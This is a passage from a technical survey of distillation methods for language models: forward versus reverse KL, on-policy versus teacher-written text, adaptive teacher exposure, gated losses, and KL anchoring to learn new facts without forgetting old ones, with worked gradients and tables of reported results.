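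Suppose a question has two correct answers, "it passes through you" and "nothing happens", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. When the teacher's prompt contains the first answer, it gives them 0.90 and 0.10. When the prompt contains the second, it gives them 0.15 and 0.85. The demonstrations appear in the same 60:40 proportion, so the average of the teachers is $0.6\times0.90+0.4\times0.15=0.60$, and forward KL would leave the student unchanged. The geometric mean gives the first answer about 0.65. If the new student's answers then serve as demonstrations, with the same two teachers, that probability rises to about 0.70. The more common answer gains each time, although both are correct. KL-control with equal scores for both answers would keep the 60:40 ratio.

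This sharpening happens only if the demonstrations, on average, boost the more common answer more than the less common one. That is likely, because most demonstrations are examples of the more common answer.

To measure the effect, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. Several chains of nodes led out from a starting point, and some reached a target node. Each chain had a theme, such as birds or fruits. Some routes were shorter and therefore easier. The self-distilled model did well on new graphs like those in training, but it used fewer kinds of route than models trained with GRPO. It failed almost completely on graphs where a missing link blocked the chains to one of the two target nodes. Giving the teacher varied demonstrations from other models didn't restore the variety.

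They also trained two models on multiple-choice science questions, with three runs of each method. The table shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly on a single attempt and the percentage with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

| Model and training | One attempt | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
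| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Averaging the losses from three teachers with different demonstrations didn't help, because the average reverse KL to several teachers is still lowest at their geometric mean.

The last column needs careful interpretation when the goal is truthfulness. If a question has four options, random guessing would find the right one at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time, so a lower figure may mean only that the model guesses less. But it also means that when the self-distilled model is wrong, it tends to repeat the same wrong answer. Methods that estimate certainty from agreement between samples, such as the certainty-based score of Tian and colleagues, could then treat its mistakes as reliable.

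The derivation assumes a frozen teacher, but the teacher in these experiments was a slowly updated moving average of the student's weights. This probably adds to the loss of diversity, because the teacher's distribution narrows along with the student's.

### Showing the teacher less of the answer

Several proposals from 2026 limit the influence of the privileged answer. In *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary how much of the reference solution goes into the teacher's prompt. They keep the final answer and the first part of the reasoning, and cut the rest. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, including half the reasoning worked better than including all of it. The distance between teacher and student grew as the prompt included more of the reasoning. The full solution worked best on easy problems, and the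 final answer alone worked best on hard ones.

Han and colleagues therefore trained a small controller to choose the amount during training. It sets one value, keeps it for several updates, and gets a reward based mainly on how much the student's loss falls afterwards. Compared with On-Policy Self-Distillation, this raised average accuracy by 0.95 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2.05 for the 4-billion and 2.33 for the 8-billion. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes a related method, PAINT, which hides parts of the solution according to how much it overlaps with the student's attempt.

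Hiding part of the reasoning would do little for a question such as when somebody was born, because the whole solution is the final answer, which Han and colleagues always show the teacher. A developer could instead give the teacher a hint or a less direct source, but neither paper tests this.

In *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, He, Li and Chen (2026) do not treat the answer as something for the student to learn from. They first measured how extra context changed the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to each token of a smaller model's mathematics solutions. Correct and incorrect answers in the prompt often affected the same tokens, and in 88.7% of those cases they moved the probability in the same direction. General instructions to be careful or to be quick affected about as many tokens as the answers did. Words like "maybe" and "however" were affected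 most, while digits and mathematical symbols were rarely affected. The measure counted changes as small as about 1% in a token's probability. Still, much of what an informed teacher adds in long solutions seems to be a response to having any extra text, regardless of its content.

The method from He and colleagues uses a helpful and a misleading context to find the range over which the teacher's log probability for a token varies. The student then learns only from the part of the gap between its log probability and the teacher's that lies outside this range. Suppose the teacher's log probability is −0.5 without extra context, −0.8 with one of the contexts and −0.6 with the other, while the student's is −1.2. Ordinary distillation would use the full gap of 0.7, while this method uses only the 0.4 between −1.2 and −0.8. The method kept 52 to 65% of the total gap, and they report better results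 than with standard on-policy distillation.

They tested the method only on mathematics, and it could remove useful corrections on factual questions. When a correct document and a false one push the probability of "passes" in opposite directions, that token has a wide range, so the student would learn less from the very word that separates the true answer from the myth.

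## Choosing the divergence and the text on which it is measured

Once a developer has a target distribution, they still have to choose the direction of the KL divergence and the text that supplies the prefixes. These choices can determine whether training teaches the student a fact that it hardly ever produces.

### The gradient for a rare true answer

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false alternative. The target gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.001. The gradient of each loss with respect to the true answer's logit shows how strongly that loss moves the student toward the target.

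Raising the logit $z_a$ of alternative $a$ changes every probability, because they must still sum to 1:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(v)}{\partial z_a}=\pi(v)\big(\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi(a)\big)$$

The bracket $\mathbf 1[v=a]$ is 1 when $v$ is $a$ and 0 otherwise. In forward KL, only the term $-\sum_v T(v)\log\pi(v)$ depends on the student, which leads to the same gradient as in the gum example, the student's probability minus the target's:

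$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,\pi)=-\sum_v T(v)\big(\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi(a)\big)=\pi(a)-T(a)$$

This gives 0.001 − 0.9 = −0.899. For reverse KL, the product rule gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,T)&=\sum_v \pi(v)\big(\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi(a)\big)\left(\log\frac{\pi(v)}{T(v)}+1\right)\\
&=\pi(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{T(a)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,T)\right]
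\end{aligned}$$

The 1 in the last bracket drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. In the example, the logarithm is −6.80 and the divergence is 2.29, so the gradient is 0.001 × (−6.80 − 2.29), or about −0.0091. This gradient is about 99 times weaker than the one from forward KL.

The factor $\pi(a)$ at the front causes the difference. Many implementations estimate reverse KL from the one token the student samples. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of $\log T-\log\pi$ for that token. In the example, the true answer would get a reward of 6.80, but the student writes it only once in a thousand attempts. In the other 999, it writes the false answer and gets −2.30.

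The next table keeps the target at 0.9 and varies the student's starting probability.

| Student's probability for the true answer | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| 0.3 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | −0.89 | −0.067 |
| 0.001 | −0.899 | −0.0091 |

Reverse KL has no disadvantage on the gum question, where the base model already gives the true answer a probability of 0.30. It does worse when the student lacks the fact. The student often already gives some probability to the truth about a common misconception, but often lacks obscure dates, so a loss that works well on TruthfulQA may still fail to teach a date.

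A student that can represent any distribution and trains for long enough reaches the same target with forward or reverse KL, because both divergences are zero only there. The training time can differ a lot, however. If the two logits were free parameters and training used the same small step size for both divergences, raising the true answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 14 times as many steps with reverse KL as with forward KL.

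### A student that cannot match the target

When the student can't represent the target, the two directions also lead to different places. Suppose a question asks for a pioneer of computing, and the target splits its probability evenly between "Ada Lovelace" and "Grace Hopper". The student has to choose the first name and the last name independently. Let $a$ be its probability for "Ada" and $b$ its probability for "Lovelace". The forward KL is

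$$-\log 2-\tfrac12\log(ab)-\tfrac12\log\big((1-a)(1-b)\big)$$

and is lowest at $a=b=\tfrac12$. The student then produces four names equally often, and half of its outputs are "Ada Hopper" or "Grace Lovelace", who do not exist in the target at all. Forward KL leads here because it becomes infinite if the student gives either real name a probability of zero, while the invented names cost it only the probability they take away from the real ones.

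Reverse KL becomes infinite if the student gives any probability to a name that the target excludes. The student can avoid both invented names only by always saying "Ada Lovelace" or always saying "Grace Hopper", and either choice has a reverse KL of $\log 2$. Reverse KL would still favor always naming one woman if the target had no zeros. With a target of 0.005 for each invented name and 0.495 for each real one, that choice would have a reverse KL of 0.70, compared with 1.61 for the even mixture of four names.

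An actual language model chooses the last name after writing the first, so it would have no trouble with these two. The restriction represents anything a student is too small to store, such as which of two obscure chemists was born in which town. Forward KL then trains the student to pair real names with real towns in ways that the teacher rarely would, producing statements that are fluent and plausible but false. Reverse KL avoids most of these false statements but also drops true alternatives.

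Dropping alternatives makes the student more truthful only if it keeps a true one. If the target assigned a probability of 0.6 to a wrong name and 0.4 to the right one, reverse KL would train this student to give the wrong name every time.

This behaviour was the original argument for reverse KL in language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it by fitting a single bell curve to a target with several peaks. Forward KL spreads the curve over all the peaks, while reverse KL puts it on one. *MiniLLM* (2023) trained small student models with reverse KL on text that the students mostly wrote themselves. The same year, Wen and colleagues extended distillation to other f-divergences, the family that f-DPG also covers.

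Neither direction has a general advantage in later comparisons. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a 546-million-parameter student distilled from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher had a cross-entropy on ordinary text of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. But cross-entropy is forward KL plus a constant, so this measure favours a student trained with forward KL.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter one on mathematics problems, testing every combination of KL direction and prefix source. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 percentage points. When they used the 4-billion-parameter teacher and trained on only the first 128 tokens of the student's own answers, the student scored 34.3% on the MATH500 benchmark with forward KL and 42.7% with reverse KL.

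However, reverse KL made the student's output less diverse. When training covered 4,096 tokens, the student's entropy fell close to zero, many of its answers approached the length limit, and it was slightly less likely than the forward-KL student to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. It was also a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. In one case, reinforcement learning lowered the reverse-KL student's MATH500 score from about 45% to 36% but raised the forward-KL student's from about 40% to 45%. Mixing the two losses prevented the entropy collapse in long training, provided forward KL had a large share.

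Reverse KL tends to narrow the student's distribution. But according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), when the gap between teacher and student is large enough, reverse KL behaves like forward KL and makes the student's distribution more spread out than the teacher's. The paper's language-model experiments showed no such effect on average, although it may occur at some prefixes.

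### How the direction affects copied errors

The weak gradient for rare tokens can also be useful, because a teacher's mistakes may be rare in the student too. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving teachers an error at a controlled rate. The task was to score eight items in a structured list, and they fine-tuned teachers from four model families to end the list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. The students made this mistake in at most one of 808 samples. Each student then trained on its own text for 42 steps, with either forward or reverse KL.

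Forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points in every model pair. The reverse-KL students still learned from the teacher elsewhere in the list, so the training worked.

To check the cause, Li, Jiang and colleagues rescaled the reverse-KL gradient only at the one position where the error occurs, giving it the size the forward-KL gradient would have had there and keeping its direction. In both model pairs they tried, the students then copied the error in every run. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two losses because it changes only the quantity that the formula identifies.

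Reverse KL delays such errors but doesn't always prevent them. After 210 training steps, three of eight Qwen3 students made the error as often as the teacher. The actual speeds also didn't follow the simple formula, because the same weights produce the logits at every prefix, so an update at one prefix affects the others.

How often the student already makes the error matters more. Qwen3 students that initially made the error in just 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps, even with reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore gives little protection against a myth that the teacher and student share. A base model that says 60% of the time that swallowed gum stays in the body for seven years already makes the error far more often than those students did. Reverse KL could give some protection against a teacher's odd mistake about an obscure person,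 but the same short training run would probably also fail to pass on the teacher's correct facts that are unfamiliar to the student.

### Why train on the student's own text

When a student is used, it continues its own text, so one unusual word changes the prefix for everything after it. Off-policy training doesn't specifically teach the student how to continue from these prefixes. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) explains that this mismatch can accumulate over an answer. If a student has a 2% chance at each token of departing from the kind of text it trained on, 64% of its 50-token answers contain at least one departure.

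On-policy training includes prefixes that follow the student's own mistakes. Zhao, Xin and colleagues found that on-policy training raised average accuracy by 1.80 points over teacher-written text for the same number of training steps, and by 3.55 points when training covered 4,096 tokens. It had much less effect on entropy and answer length than the KL direction did.

For the same number of steps, on-policy training takes more computation than training on fixed text, because the student has to generate new text throughout and the teacher has to process all of it. With fixed text, the developer can compute the teacher's probabilities once and store them. In one comparison by Zhao, Xin and colleagues, training on stored probabilities brought the student to 38 to 40% on MATH500 with substantially less computation than on-policy training needed to reach the same range.

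On-policy training also shares a limit with score-based targets, since the student rarely writes a fact it doesn't know.

### Two separate bottlenecks in learning new facts

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) measured both problems with facts that no model could have known beforehand. The facts came from a document of 64 lines, each pairing a key with a random code. The teacher was Qwen3-1.7B with the document in its prompt, and the student was the same model without it. After 400 training steps, the student was tested on giving each code exactly.

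They varied the length of the codes from 2 to 128 characters and the size of the alphabet from 2 to 62. A larger alphabet makes each character harder to guess, and a longer code requires more correct tokens in a row. For each type of code, they trained students with forward and reverse KL, on teacher text and on the student's own text.

The KL direction mattered more than the choice of text. Even on short digit codes, one of the easier types, both forward-KL students had learned all they could within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL students were still improving at step 400. As the alphabet grew, the reverse-KL students learned fewer and fewer of the codes, while the forward-KL students still learned nearly all of them. Training the reverse-KL student on the teacher's text made almost no difference because, although that text contains the right characters, the gradient for raising their probability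 is still tiny.

Once the loss was forward KL, the source of the text limited what the student could learn. Suppose the code is ABCD, where each letter stands for a digit, and the student writes X first. Every later comparison with the teacher then follows X, so none of them teaches the student what comes after A, AB or ABC. The student has to learn the first digit before it gets regular practice on the second. If all ten digits are equally likely, an untrained student would write the first four correctly only once in 10,000 attempts on average. Training on teacher text supplies all the correct prefixes at once.

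Cho and colleagues separated this effect from general difficulty by comparing two sets of codes that were almost equally improbable under the untrained model, at 185 and 184 nats (the negative natural logarithm of the probability). The codes were 23 tokens long in one set and 64 in the other. On-policy forward KL worked for the shorter codes but collapsed for the longer ones, even though each of their tokens was easier to guess. Off-policy forward KL still did well on the longer codes. On-policy training worked again when the 64-token codes were easier overall, at 78 nats.

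Random codes exaggerate the problem because the first half of a code doesn't help predict the second. Names and technical terms have more structure. Cho and colleagues say the test isolates the two mechanisms but can't show how often they dominate with ordinary documents.

### A gate that adjusts both choices at each token

Cho and colleagues' method, Adaptive-Policy Distillation, starts from on-policy reverse KL and departs from it only where teacher and student disagree strongly. At each position it computes the forward KL from teacher to student, $\kappa_t$, and turns it into a gate between 0 and 1:

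$$g_t=1-e^{-\kappa_t/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is not a softmax temperature. It sets how much disagreement is needed to open the gate. Writing $q_t$ for the teacher's distribution and $\pi_t$ for the student's, the next token of the training text comes from the mixture

$$m_t=(1-g_t)\,\pi_t+g_t\,q_t$$

and the loss at that position is

$$(1-g_t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,q_t)+g_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

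In the earlier example, the teacher gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, so the forward KL is 5.89. With $\tau=3$, the gate is 0.86. The training text then contains the true answer 77% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the gradient on its logit is −0.77 instead of −0.0091. Once the student gives the true answer a probability of 0.85, the gate falls to 0.004, and training is almost entirely on-policy reverse KL again.

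Cho and colleagues tested this on real documents: 20 research papers on language processing from the QASPER dataset and 20 biomedical articles from BioASQ. They trained a separate model on each document with 600 to 1,300 questions. Another model wrote the questions, and the base model answered them with the document in its context. Each trained model then answered about 100 test questions, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without the document in its context.

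The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The QASPER score is F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The BioASQ score is mean reciprocal rank, in which a question scores 1 if the first answer in the ranked list is right, 0.5 if the first right answer is second, and so on.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | Qwen3-8B, QASPER | Qwen3-8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
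| None | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| On-policy reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.276 |
| Off-policy forward KL, fixed answers | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same answers | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Off-policy forward KL, new answers each time | 0.515 | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.413 |
| Adaptive-Policy Distillation | 0.558 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.426 |
| None, with the document in view | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

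On-policy reverse KL was the weakest trained method in the table for both models and both datasets. The adaptive method was the best, but the models it trained still performed far worse than a model that could read the document. Putting a reference in the prompt is therefore still a much more reliable way to get truthful answers than training on it in this way.

Hard labels also beat basic soft-label distillation on the same fixed answers with Llama-3.1, but the order was reversed with Qwen3, so these results don't favor either method in general. On QASPER, 2 of the 20 Llama models trained with soft labels, and none of those trained with hard labels, had degenerated into giving one answer, such as "yes", to a large share of the questions. This may explain part of the difference on QASPER, but it can't explain the difference on BioASQ, where neither method produced such a model.

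Generating new teacher answers throughout training helped soft-label training (forward KL) more than hard-label training (plain fine-tuning). For Llama-3.1 on BioASQ, new answers raised the score with forward KL from 0.399 to 0.464, while the score with plain fine-tuning stayed almost unchanged at 0.441. A developer who reuses one stored set of teacher answers to save computation may therefore lose much of the benefit of soft labels.

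A further experiment with Llama-3.1 on BioASQ varied the loss and the text independently. "Gated" means the adaptive version of each.

| Source of the text | Reverse KL | Gated loss | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.472 | 0.450 |
| Gated | 0.309 | 0.486 | 0.479 |
| Teacher | 0.310 | 0.481 | 0.464 |

As with the random codes, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of text. Changing only the loss from reverse to forward KL raised the score from 0.324 to 0.450. Changing only the text from the student's to the teacher's did not help.

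The gate needed to open at only a few positions. With $\tau=10$, the teacher supplied 2 to 3% of the probability used to choose tokens, and the score was 0.444. A constant gate of 0.25 at every position scored about the same, at 0.445. This suggests that most of the shortfall comes from the few tokens that carry the document's facts.

The advantage of the full method over simpler ones is less certain. Cho and colleagues used one random seed, 42, for every run. In tests across the 20 documents per dataset, the adaptive method was significantly better than forward KL with new teacher answers in three of the four settings, but the threshold was 10%, with no correction for multiple comparisons. They also chose $\tau$ on separate development documents, while the rival methods mostly kept the settings from their original papers. On the 62 QASPER questions written by people, the adaptive Llama model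 scored 0.453 and plain fine-tuning scored 0.471, a difference that was not significant.

The main extra requirement is memory, because the teacher has to stay loaded while the student generates text. Each training step took about as long as a step of on-policy distillation, or less. All the methods also lowered the models' scores on unrelated tests, and the drop was larger for Llama-3.1 than for Qwen3.

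### Does the teacher correct a false claim or continue it?

On-policy training assumes that the teacher gives good guidance on whatever the student has written. Suppose the student begins its answer with "it stays for seven years because". A teacher that would have predicted "passes" after "it" now has to predict the next word of an explanation for a myth. It could predict a retraction, but much of its training text stays consistent with what came before.

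If teacher and student both continue the explanation, their distributions are similar and the loss is low. The useful correction comes earlier, at the prefix "it", where the teacher gives "stays" a low probability. The loss still includes that position, so on-policy training can discourage the false claim. But it is only one token, and a long answer may follow it with hundreds more on which the loss rewards a convincing defence of the myth.

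In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much a student's text can affect a teacher. They had teachers complete mathematics solutions that a student had begun. The table gives the teachers' average accuracy, in per cent, on five competition benchmarks.

| Teacher | Alone | After half the student's answer | After 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
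| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.6 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

These figures don't prove that the teachers followed the students' errors, because Zhang and colleagues did not have the teachers continue their own half-written answers for comparison. Some of the drop may come from having less room to solve the problem, or from unfamiliar wording. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates correct from incorrect student answers and reports that the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as it was given longer prefixes of the incorrect ones. It proposes training on the whole answer when it is correct and only on an initial part when it is incorrect.

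Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, looked at the effect on the student. They selected 1,034 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most 75% of the time and trained on 904 of them, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They changed the student in several ways, including full fine-tuning and adding learned vectors to a frozen model, and used both KL directions. Accuracy was lower after training in all eight configurations that they counted, even though the KL divergence on the student's text kept falling.

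The same software raised the score of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems, the 1,319 school mathematics questions in the GSM8K test set. Yang and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation works when most of the student's prefixes are correct, and can reinforce errors when training concentrates on problems the student fails.

The evidence for that explanation is suggestive at best. The main test had only 30 problems. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. All the configurations used the same problems, so the eight declines are not independent. On another test of 30 problems, the two fully fine-tuned models each solved one more than before. The GSM8K comparison changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty together, so it can't show which mattered.

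Yang and colleagues also did not examine what the teacher predicted after specific errors. In a single run, training the student to imitate correct reference solutions, which contain no student errors, lowered accuracy by 11.7 points. Something besides incorrect prefixes may therefore make this set of problems hard to learn from. The evidence is stronger that KL can fall without the student getting more answers right.

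Zhang and colleagues trained the teacher itself to recover by giving it unfinished student answers and using reinforcement learning to reward continuations that reached the right result. The Qwen3-4B teacher's accuracy when continuing from half a student answer rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, although its accuracy when answering alone fell by 6.6 points. Students of the retrained teachers improved by 0.8 to 3.8 points more than students of the original teachers. Giving the teacher the same amount of practice on whole problems helped less in the two pairings where the researchers tested it.

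None of these experiments measured how often a teacher retracts a false factual claim. A mathematical error can lead to a contradiction that the teacher notices later, but a wrong date of birth may be consistent with everything that follows. A teacher with the correct date in its prompt has more reason to retract the wrong one, but a developer should test whether it does so on the student's actual mistakes.

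### When on-policy distillation works

A higher test score doesn't make a model a good teacher for on-policy training. In an April 2026 study of when such training succeeds and fails, Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the teacher should reason in a similar way to the student and have abilities that the student's own training did not already provide.

For the first condition, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had similar mathematics scores. The student became more accurate with the teacher whose 16 or so most likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. The overlap with the other teacher caught up during training, but the student's accuracy did not.

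The second condition comes from a more surprising result. Reinforcement learning had improved one student, the 1.5-billion-parameter model JustRL-1.5B. Training it to match its earlier version undid the improvement, as expected. Training it to match a 7-billion-parameter relative of that earlier version had nearly the same effect, although the larger model scored slightly higher than the student. Teachers that had undergone additional reinforcement learning produced much larger gains.

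Li, Zuo and colleagues found that in successful training, the overlap between the teacher's and student's likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%. These shared tokens held 97 to 99% of the probability. When the researchers computed the loss only on the shared tokens, the student improved about as much as with the standard method. On-policy reverse KL therefore seems to work mainly by shifting probability among tokens that are already likely under the student.

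A loss computed only on the student's most likely tokens suits correcting a misconception, where "passes" and "stays" are both likely after "it", but not teaching a missing fact, because a name outside those tokens never enters the loss. The "new knowledge" in this work also consists of skills from further training in mathematics, not new facts about the world.

The length of the answers also matters. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how much a teacher could improve on the student's accuracy by taking over partway through a long solution. The improvement was 0.37 after 1,000 tokens but only 0.02 after 16,000. Training worked best with a limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per answer. With a limit of 15,000, the student's predictions became erratic, first at the end of its answers and then progressively earlier.

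The 7-billion-parameter teacher that failed to improve its student still gave correct student answers a higher average reward than incorrect ones in about 75% of pairs, about as often as a successful teacher did. A developer who checks only whether the teacher gives correct answers higher rewards could therefore wrongly expect the student to improve.

One remedy is to start off-policy. Li, Zuo and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on 200,000 answers from the teacher, then switched to on-policy training. This gave higher accuracy than on-policy training alone, and the difference lasted to the end of training. Cho and colleagues tried the same order on documents, with mixed results. After fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, on-policy reverse KL improved Qwen3 on both datasets, but it barely helped Llama-3.1 on QASPER and lowered its BioASQ score from 0.446 to 0.409. Starting off-policy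 may not be enough to teach the student missing facts if the next stage returns to reverse KL.

Li, Zuo and colleagues found that using prompts from the teacher's own training also helped, even when only the wording of the instructions changed. Using only these prompts made the student's distribution much narrower, so the researchers suggest mixing in others.

### Matching the choices to the goal

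The recommendations below rest mostly on experiments with mathematics, documents and artificial errors, since few studies have compared these choices on truthfulness itself.

| Goal | KL direction | Text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misconception when the true answer is already fairly likely | Reverse | Student's own, in short answers | The teacher may share the misconception |
| Teach a fact that the student almost never produces | Forward | Teacher's, with new answers during training | The student also copies the teacher's rare errors |
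| Teach a document while practising on the student's own text | Both, with a gate | A mixture of teacher's and student's | Higher memory use and limited evidence |
| Keep several true answers available | Forward | Either | A student that is too small may combine them into false ones |
| Avoid copying errors that are rare in the student | Reverse, in a short run | Student's own | Unfamiliar true facts are delayed too |
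| Keep computing costs low | Forward | Fixed, with stored teacher probabilities | Little practice at recovering from the student's own mistakes |

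## Teaching new facts without losing old ones

Training a language model on facts it doesn't know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses existing knowledge or skills when it trains on something new. Distribution matching can partly prevent this by adding a second KL term to the loss, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy, called the anchor.

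### How new facts displace old ones

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem in PaLM 2-S, a now-dated Google model. The researchers first sorted short factual questions by how reliably the model could already answer them. For each question, they used ten prompts with different examples and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right for all ten prompts. Facts in between fell into two other categories.

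The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done no harm. But when a model trained only on unknown facts continued to 50 epochs, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. A model trained only on highly known facts still scored 98.4%.

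Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy on the whole test set, in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model learns only the known half and 36.4% when it learns everything. Early stopping therefore prevents the loss mainly by not teaching the new facts, which makes it unsuitable when a developer wants the model to learn them.

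### An anchor taken after one epoch

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. The questions asked for the country of a place, the capital of a country, or the language or country of origin of an artistic work. The researchers tried each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt and kept only those the model answered correctly every time or never. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and measured forgetting on other known facts held out of training.

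The method, which they call self-distillation, starts with one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on the known facts. This teaches the question-and-answer format without adding facts. A frozen copy of the model at that point becomes the anchor $q$, and training continues on both sets of facts with this loss at each token:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(y^\star)+\lambda\,\tau^2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\tau\,\|\,\pi_\tau)$$

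The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the correct token $y^\star$, and the second is forward KL from the anchor, computed on the same training examples. The weight $\lambda$ is 1, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5, which sharpens both distributions and so gives the most likely tokens more influence.

For a new fact, the two terms pull in opposite directions. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the anchor gives the new one a probability of 0.001. Cross-entropy alone would push the student's probability $p$ for that answer towards 1. The gradient of the combined loss is zero when

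$$p-1+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\approx 0$$

which gives $p\approx0.63$. The new answer is then the more likely one, so a model that always picks its most likely answer gets the question right. Training doesn't have to remove the old alternative completely. For a known fact, the anchor already favours the correct answer and the two terms largely agree.

With standard fine-tuning, accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at about 93% while the model was learning the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. With the anchor, the drop was about 2 points. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

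| Training | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from the snapshot's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| KL anchor | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Attention layers only | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Known facts only | 95.8 | – |

In the last row, a model fine-tuned without new facts kept its old ones, so fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the loss. The four rows below standard fine-tuning limit changes to the weights. Weight decay shrinks all weights towards zero, while elastic weight consolidation puts a higher penalty on changes to weights that seem important for old knowledge. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. This method was at a disadvantage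 because it normally needs data from the original training, and Kaplan and colleagues had to estimate each weight's importance from known facts instead.

Anchoring to a snapshot taken before any fine-tuning slowed the learning of new facts and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of all the snapshots tried, possibly because it hindered learning the format. The snapshot from the first epoch protected old facts better than later snapshots did. A larger $\lambda$ protected more old facts but slowed the learning of new ones.

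The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Held-out accuracy ended at about 85 to 86% with standard fine-tuning and about 95% with the anchor. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy more on facts that the models had known less reliably, from about 63% to 45% for Llama and from 68% to 49% for Qwen. The anchor kept both models at 62 to 65% on these facts.

Training only on well-known facts also does harm. It cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts the model could produce only occasionally from about 16% to 4 or 5%. With standard fine-tuning or the anchor, accuracy fell only to about 13 to 14%.

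### Ordinary instruction data

Because most fine-tuning data isn't a list of facts, Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, with the same anchor settings. Another model identified the examples that contained facts and wrote questions about them. The test used 229 of these questions that Qwen had reliably answered correctly in the sorting step, before fine-tuning.

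| Model | Held-out facts, final | Change from peak | Change from start | Preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.0% | – | – | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 | 50.5% |
| KL anchor | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 | 47.2% |

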